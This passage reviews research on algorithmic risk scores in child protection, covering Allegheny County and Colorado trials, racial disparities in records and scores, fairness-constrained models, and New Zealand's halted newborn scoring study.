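*Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems* (Keddell, 2016) argues from such evidence that findings are too poor a substitute for abuse to justify scoring individuals. Keddell also notes that when researchers extended the New Zealand model to all births, 25.5% of the top-scored tenth had a finding, compared with 48% in the original study. That comparison overstates the decline, because a tenth of all babies is a much larger and less troubled group than a tenth of babies in families on benefits. If each model flags about 5% of all children, the figures are 32% and 37%. Her main objection is stronger because it applies however well a model predicts findings.

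### Checks against injuries and deaths

One response is to check whether the scores also track harms recorded by someone outside the agency. The Allegheny team and doctors at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh matched 16,371 of the 64,371 children in the county's reports with hospital visits. Among children whose highest score was 20, 3.14% had been treated for a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those with a score of 1, a ratio of 17. The ratio for accidental falls was only 1.4. This contrast is encouraging because a score that merely identified families who often go to hospital should have predicted falls nearly as well as assaults.

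Some of those visits took place before the report that produced the score, so the ratios don't measure only how well scores predict later visits. A second analysis used only scores from the two years before a visit. Children later treated for an assault had an average score of 15, compared with 12 for those treated for a fall, which is a real difference but a smaller one than the ratio of 17 suggests.

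Deaths and near-deaths are the most serious outcomes and the hardest to test predictions against. The tool would have placed 49% of the 123 children involved in such cases in the group marked for mandatory investigation. However, many of the reports came at the same time as the injury or after it. Someone had called about the child more than 50 days beforehand in only 21 cases. Screeners had closed 10 of those 21 calls (48%), close to the 52% they closed among all discretionary calls. In this tiny sample, they did no better than chance at identifying the children in most danger. The developers could calculate scores for 18 of the calls, and half scored 15 or above, which put them in the top 30% of the ranking.

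The Colorado researchers had more cases because they used records from the whole Denver area. They compared children who scored 17 or higher, roughly the top fifth, with all the others, and counted fatal and near-fatal incidents more than 60 days after the scored report. The rate of these incidents was 3.9 times as high in the high-scoring group (95% confidence interval 2.64 to 5.76). This is good evidence that a model fitted to predict removals also detects some of the risk of severe harm.

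It is much weaker evidence for some groups of children. The relative risk was 5.63 for Hispanic children but 1.40 for Black children, with an interval of 0.51 to 3.87. The data are therefore compatible with high-scoring Black children having nearly four times the risk of other Black children, and also with there being no difference. Vaithianathan and colleagues say that the differences between groups aren't statistically significant because the intervals overlap. The intervals for Black and Hispanic children do overlap, but those for Hispanic and non-Hispanic children don't when children whose ethnicity is missing from the records are excluded. In that comparison, the non-Hispanic interval ends at 2.82 and the Hispanic interval starts at 3.17.

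The same scores had passed the researchers' main fairness test, because Black and Hispanic children were removed about as often as other children with the same score. A given score can therefore indicate the same chance of removal for every group but different chances of severe harm. The researchers recommended warning call screeners about this.

### The argument over biased records

Dare and Gambrill reply that the racial disparities predate the tool and that a high score leads to help rather than punishment. They also argue that unequal scores needn't be a concern if they reflect unequal need, but they note that poverty alone didn't seem to explain the gap in Allegheny County.

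Dare and Gambrill also cite the developers' finding that screeners were more inclined to close calls about Black children when a field screen (a preliminary safety check) was required, but more inclined to investigate Black children than white ones when it wasn't. They offer this as an example of the transparency that models bring. The finding is better evidence for giving screeners more information, since an analyst could have found the same pattern in the county's files without building a risk model.

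Keddell's objection is that biased records make the scores themselves wrong. She cites a study of young people in detention in the United States, which compared what they said about their childhoods with their court records. Abuse was about equally common in each group's own accounts, but it was much more likely to be on file for Black youths:

| | Reported having been abused | Had a court record of abuse |
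|---|---|---|
| White | 86% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 7% |
| African American | 83% | 19% |

A model fitted to such records would rate the Black children as higher risk, even though the groups' own accounts barely differ. Refitting the model later may not correct the mistake. If screeners close a low-scored call and nobody reports the child again, the low score will look correct in the new data.

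Another American study that Keddell describes found bias in both directions. People reported Black children without good grounds more often than other children, and also missed more of the Black children who were being abused. Lowering Black families' scores would reduce the first error but increase the second. Keddell also accepts that many of her criticisms apply to human decision-makers, which is Dare's point, but she argues that an algorithm makes the bias harder to see and makes it seem objective.

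Dare and Gambrill's answer is weakest on design. It defends using a tool despite unequal records, but an agency can also choose between tools. Before the launch, Allegheny County chose a version that left out race. This lowered Black children's share of the group marked for mandatory investigation from 56% to 51%, and the tool still caught 49% of the deaths and near-deaths.

Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023) looked for more choices of this kind in a later version of the tool. Their audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, was a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. When they refitted the model without data on juvenile probation, which flagged 27% of Black households and 9% of others, the AUC fell from 73.9% to 73.7%. It fell by the same amount when they left out every variable recording whether someone had ever been in jail, on probation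 or eligible for public benefits.

The gain in equality was also small. Among households with five or more people on the call, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Removing the "ever" variables reduced the gap to 15.6 points.

The county's use of the highest score in each household seems to matter more. When Samant and colleagues scored children one at a time, Black and non-Black children were spread similarly across most scores. Under the county's rules for whole households, 33% of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20% of others. The developers had mostly reported accuracy for individual children, although screeners act on one result per household. By some measures, the tool did worse when the auditors tested it by household.

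The audit undermines Dare and Gambrill's remark that it is hard to conceive of an ethical argument against the most accurate instrument. Taken literally, that remark would require the county to keep the probation records for 0.2 points of AUC. The audit doesn't show, however, that unaided screeners would treat Black families more equally.

Barmomanesh tested a more direct remedy in New Zealand by fitting a model under constraints that push the error rates for Māori and other children closer together. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the same score no longer corresponded as closely to the same risk in both groups. The constrained model would have referred 80% of the Māori children who had a later concern, compared with 70% under existing decisions. It would also have referred 52% of the Māori children who had no later concern, compared with 43% under existing decisions.

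Whether the constraints harmed Pacific children, whom they grouped with Europeans and others, depends on the comparison. Existing decisions referred 58% of the Pacific children who had no later concern, and the constrained model would have referred 56%. Barmomanesh concludes that the constraints did these children no harm. But the ordinary model, with the same overall accuracy, would have referred only 44% of those with no later concern. It would also have missed more of the Pacific children who did have a later concern.

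## What happened when caseworkers saw the scores, and where scores were refused

The studies of past records compare a model's errors with caseworkers' errors. This doesn't quite test Dare's view, because he never proposed replacing caseworkers with a formula. The better test is whether workers who see a score make better decisions than similar workers who don't. That doesn't depend only on the score's accuracy, since workers might all ignore an accurate score, and a mediocre one might still help by saving them the time it takes to read a long file.

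### Two trials in Colorado

Douglas County, which had borrowed the Allegheny ethics review, introduced its tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Teams of caseworkers there meet to decide which reports to investigate, and the county chose at random which teams saw the scores.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), an account of a later trial in another Colorado county, reports that the Douglas County researchers found only slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted the work, and the trial was too small to detect effects on children. The method of assignment made effects even harder to detect, because a family reported more than once could go first to a team without scores and later to a team with them. If half the teams have scores, a family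 reported three times has a seven-in-eight chance of going to a team with scores at least once, which leaves few families with repeated reports for comparison.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the small effect. The researchers analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, covering 207 reports, some with scores and some without. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the model gave too much weight to old history and left out the context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. Dare had worried that a high score would trigger confirmation bias, but these workers were more inclined to explain the score away. The recordings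 began soon after the tool was introduced, so the workers were still new to it.

Grimon and Mills's own trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. They assigned households instead of teams, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. A team heard the allegation before looking up the score, which estimated the chance that officials would remove the child from home within two years. The screen showed no score for comparison families. Workers didn't have to consult the tool, but their notes record a score in at least 73% of cases where one was available.

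The researchers then matched the children to hospital records from the whole state. They counted visits from 30 days after the first report, to exclude treatment that the agency itself had arranged. The table gives their estimates per 100 children, with 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors:

| Type of hospital visit | Visits without scores | Change with scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
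| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −6.9 | −15.3 to +1.5 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | −7.1 to +0.3 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 | −4.9 to +1.7 |
| Exposure to drugs or other substances | 7.9 | −3.4 | −6.9 to +0.1 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.2 to +0.2 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 to +0.5 |

Grimon and Mills report the 21% fall in injuries in their summary. All six estimates point in the same direction, but every interval includes zero. For injuries, the data are compatible with anything from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase.

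Grimon and Mills combined the six outcomes into one index of harm to get a clearer answer. They measured each outcome in standard deviations, so that rare and common visits counted equally, and averaged the results. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). If the whole effect came from the 73% of cases in which workers noted the score, the reduction in those cases was about 0.07 standard deviations.

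Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they didn't register this composite index in advance. Their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for trials, lists the detailed hospital outcomes, which they added in September 2022, after the trial ended but before they received the records. When they counted the separate visits instead, the reduction was 13% and the evidence was weaker (p = 0.100). The trial is a good reason to think scores can protect children, but it needs repeating before anyone relies on the 21%.

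### How the scores may have helped

Teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Among children whose reports they closed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had scores, though this is also uncertain (p just under 0.07). Investigators, who didn't see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children sent to them with the tool's help, compared with 6% of those sent without it.

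Grimon and Mills draw a possible explanation from the meeting notes, where teams with scores more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". They think the score summarised the family's past and left workers free to consider how the new allegation fitted into it. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to think about family history.

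If that explanation is right, the benefit depends on the model and the caseworkers using different information. The model used the family's record but not the current allegation, while the caseworkers had both but only minutes to put them together. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on the model being more accurate than the caseworkers, which is the premise Dare relied on.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores and ignored its workers' views. Even on assumptions that favored the model, children would have done no better than when workers saw the score and made the decision. Using the scores alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children. These estimates support Dare's advice to keep professional judgment, although no family's case in the trial was decided by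 the model.

The evidence on race is limited. Only 170 of the children were Black. Without scores, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with scores the difference nearly disappeared. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Earlier drafts also reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between groups. Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a software error, and the corrected estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

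The tool's developers supplied the scores and helped run the experiment. The study is part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who also worked on the Allegheny tool. Random assignment and external hospital records limit how much those ties could have influenced the results, but the researchers still had to choose which outcomes to emphasise.

### Results from other counties

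*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a newer trial, with different results, covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw scores placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while lower-risk cases changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

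These results fit Dare's expectation that a score would direct attention to the children at most risk. A mistake could also do more harm here, because placing a child in foster care is a much greater intrusion than the help he had in mind in New Zealand. A fall in reports is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in injuries. Reports could have fallen partly because some children no longer lived with the parents whom callers had reported.

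Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county whose software happened to display scores in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. They compared how decisions in the two sessions changed after the county introduced the tool. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, workers with scores investigated fewer low-risk reports and assigned more of the families they did investigate to a less intrusive track. Decisions about higher-risk reports didn't change, and the effects faded over time.

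This fading is a reason for caution about the results of shorter trials. Grimon and Mills also saw no benefit among children who entered in the last quarter of their trial, though they had little time to observe those children's hospital visits. An agency that adopts a tool after a promising first year may later find that its staff have returned to their old habits.

Broader comparisons are less favorable. Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (2024) drew on more than a million investigations. Haim and Vaithianathan report that it found the tools had no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments and narrowed racial gaps, but may have increased interventions in poor families. The agencies in the study used scores after deciding to investigate, so it doesn't directly test tools for screening calls.

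### Allegheny County before and after the tool

No one randomised use of the Allegheny tool, so researchers have had to compare decisions before and after its introduction in August 2016. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, of Stanford, evaluated the tool for the county in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). They counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, and a closed report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. The tool seemed to make decisions to investigate more accurate, especially for white children, but the estimates were imprecise because follow-up lasted only 17 months.

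Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, had many more years of data. They examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 on which screeners had a choice, and classed a report as Black if it involved at least one Black child. Their basic calculation is:

change in the gap = (Black rate − white rate) after − (Black rate − white rate) before

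Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated Black reports 10.9 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same risk score and similar allegations, the gap started at 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1. Differences between screeners also shrank. Before 2016, a few screeners had much larger racial gaps than their colleagues, so a family's chance of being investigated depended partly on who took the call.

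This method attributes to the tool the effects of anything else that affected Black and white families differently after 2016. Rittenhouse and colleagues could check for this in removals from home. The tool can't affect abuse allegations, which always go to investigation, so the researchers subtracted the change in the racial gap for those reports from the change for reports that screeners could close. By this measure, the tool reduced the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or 48%, though the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. They couldn't do the same check for decisions to investigate, because the county investigated every report in the comparison group.

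A smaller gap could mean that officials leave more Black children in danger, or investigate more white families for no good reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore looked at both kinds of error. Per 1,000 reports, their figures come to:

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child entered foster care within six months | 15 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
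| Investigated, but no child entered foster care within six months | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, but nothing substantiated | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Of the Allegheny findings, this one comes closest to confirming Dare and Gambrill's claim that a better instrument reduces both false positives and false negatives. When both fall, an agency doesn't need to decide how many needless investigations it would accept to avoid missing one case.

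Among the highest-scoring reports, screeners missed fewer children who later entered foster care but conducted more investigations that led to no placement, so the two kinds of error have to be weighed against each other. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the exchange was worthwhile, partly because a family may benefit from an investigation even if the child stays at home. That is plausible, but they didn't measure such benefits. The table compares simple averages before and after the launch. False positives rose among the abuse reports that the tool couldn't affect, which makes a general downward trend an unlikely explanation, but there is no similar check for missed cases.

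Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein disclose that the county hired them to build the tool, that they still work with the county, and that they have interests in a data consulting company. Rittenhouse discloses no such contract. The paper went through peer review, and the journal accepted it in May 2026. Independent replication would still be worth more here than in Colorado, because this study lacked random assignment and its results therefore depend more on the researchers' choices.

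The county has also changed the tool since its launch. In November 2018 the tool began recommending that screeners close some low-scoring reports about older children. The third version of the model arrived in July 2019, three months before the study's data end, so the study is mostly evidence about versions the county no longer uses. According to Allegheny County (2024), investigators still don't see the score, and screeners make more than 80 decisions a day.

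### When screeners depart from the score

Dare's advice to keep professional judgment assumes that workers can recognise a bad score. A fault in the Allegheny software tested this by showing screeners some incorrect scores, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the episode in 2020. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the study found that screeners' decisions had moved closer to the scores after the tool's launch, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This is encouraging, since screeners evidently used other information as well. However, the fault affected few reports and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the episode is weak evidence of how staff would cope with a serious failure.

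In a later version of that research, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that screeners' decisions with the tool were much less unequal by race and income than decisions based on the score alone would have been. Cheng and others (2022) reached a similar conclusion about race after comparing screeners' decisions with those of a hypothetical system that had no human input. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that nobody designed the tool to work without human input.

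The objection is fair if the question is whether the county should have adopted the tool, because Dare compares the tool with screeners' work before 2016. But the hypothetical system matters for his advice about judgment, since it shows what a county might lose if it acted on the score alone.

Fogliato and De-Arteaga found that the tool left disparities unchanged from earlier practice, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues found that it reduced them. The period studied may explain some of the difference. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly estimates, the overall gap narrowed sharply in 2016 and then widened again. The improvement lasted only among high-scoring reports.

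Those are mostly the reports that the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the alert. Within that group, the tool cut the racial gap in investigations by 6 percentage points, or 65%. So the longest-lasting gain in Allegheny came where the county restricted its screeners' discretion, while workers in Grimon and Mills's trial did well with full discretion.

Grimon and Mills doubt that a mandatory rule would have added much in their county. When teams couldn't see the scores, children who scored 20 and whose reports were closed went on to suffer far more harm than average, but teams that could see the scores had already found many of the children in danger. Neither study supports removing people from the decision, though the Allegheny results suggest that an agency may sometimes do better by requiring workers to justify closing a high-scoring report. Dare's general advice to keep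 human judgment doesn't settle how much discretion workers should have.

### Oregon, California and the federal government

Some agencies have decided against scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Oregon stopped using an algorithm after concerns about its effect on Black families, and that California's social services department abandoned a planned tool partly for the same reason. The later studies weaken the assumption that a tool must widen racial gaps, but they don't show that either state made a mistake, because a different model, default rule or workforce could produce different results. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn other agencies not to assume that the Allegheny findings will apply to them.

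The US government now encourages states to use algorithmic risk tools. The Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency responsible for child welfare, tells states that trials and other studies indicate the tools could improve safety, save time and reduce disparities. It is also paying for the pilots described in StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*.

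The case for safety is the strongest of the three. In Colorado, the time savings were small in one trial and not detectable in the other. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that disparities widened, but this does not show that they narrowed. According to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), the Justice Department was reportedly scrutinising Allegheny County in 2023.

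### New Zealand's halted study

In 2015, the New Zealand minister Anne Tolley stopped an observational study that was meant to find out how well the scores worked, the step before using them. The study would have scored newborn babies and then recorded what happened to them, without using the scores to decide which families to help or investigate.

An understandable objection to the study is that officials would have identified babies at high risk and then waited to see which of them came to harm. A score good enough to justify a study may seem good enough to justify offering help. Parents would also have had their newborns scored with no prospect of benefiting.

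Defenders of the study can reply that it would have taken nothing away from these babies. Doctors and social workers would have gone on reporting and helping families as before, and officials didn't yet know whether they could trust the scores. In the Colorado trial, the developers similarly calculated scores for the comparison families and withheld them from the workers. But somebody had already reported those families, and a team considered each of them, whereas a newborn with a high score might have had no one looking into her case.

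So whether the observation was defensible depends partly on who could see the names. If researchers had seen the scores but been unable to identify the babies, the study would have been much like ordinary research on medical records. If officials could have identified a baby with a very high score, they would have needed a good reason not to offer her family help.

The government lost a chance to test the model on new births before any score could influence a decision when it stopped the study. The test could have shown how often the model was wrong for Māori and other families, and how many of the babies it flagged were already known to services. The second figure would have helped fill the gap in Dare's comparison, because a model adds little to current practice if it flags only babies whom midwives and social workers already worry about.

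Halting the study was a smaller loss than it might seem, though. Researchers could learn much of what it would have shown by applying the model to earlier births and checking what later appeared in the records. The study also couldn't have shown whether scores help children, since no caseworker would have acted on the scores. Testing that would have required a trial like those in Colorado.

Research has continued in New Zealand, but the 2017 and 2025 comparisons of caseworkers with models used old cases, so they can't show whether New Zealand caseworkers would make better decisions if they saw the scores.
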